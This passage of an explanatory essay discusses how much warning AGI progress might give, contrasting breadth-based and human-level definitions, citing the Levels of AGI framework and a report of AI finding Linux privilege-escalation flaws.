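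Language models show that an AI can be broad but weaker than people for several years, which is long enough to be useful as a warning. The claim of human-level intelligence in *Nature* came a little over three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Khoja's forecast implies nearly six years from GPT-4 to a score of 95.

Single abilities can improve quickly, which leaves much less time to prepare. The professional forecasters' lead over the bots shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. *Levels of AGI* also warns that progress could accelerate once a system can learn new skills, and that the order in which it gains abilities matters. An AI that became expert in chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous even if its overall level was still low.

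A warning also helps only if people recognise it. Those who define AGI by breadth could have treated ChatGPT as the warning, while those who require human level are still arguing about whether it has come. *Levels of AGI* associates most extreme risks with its top two levels, where a system outperforms nearly everyone at most tasks. But Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let an ordinary user take control of a computer. An attacker could use such a tool even if it were bad at unrelated tasks, such as judging research proposals or preparing food.
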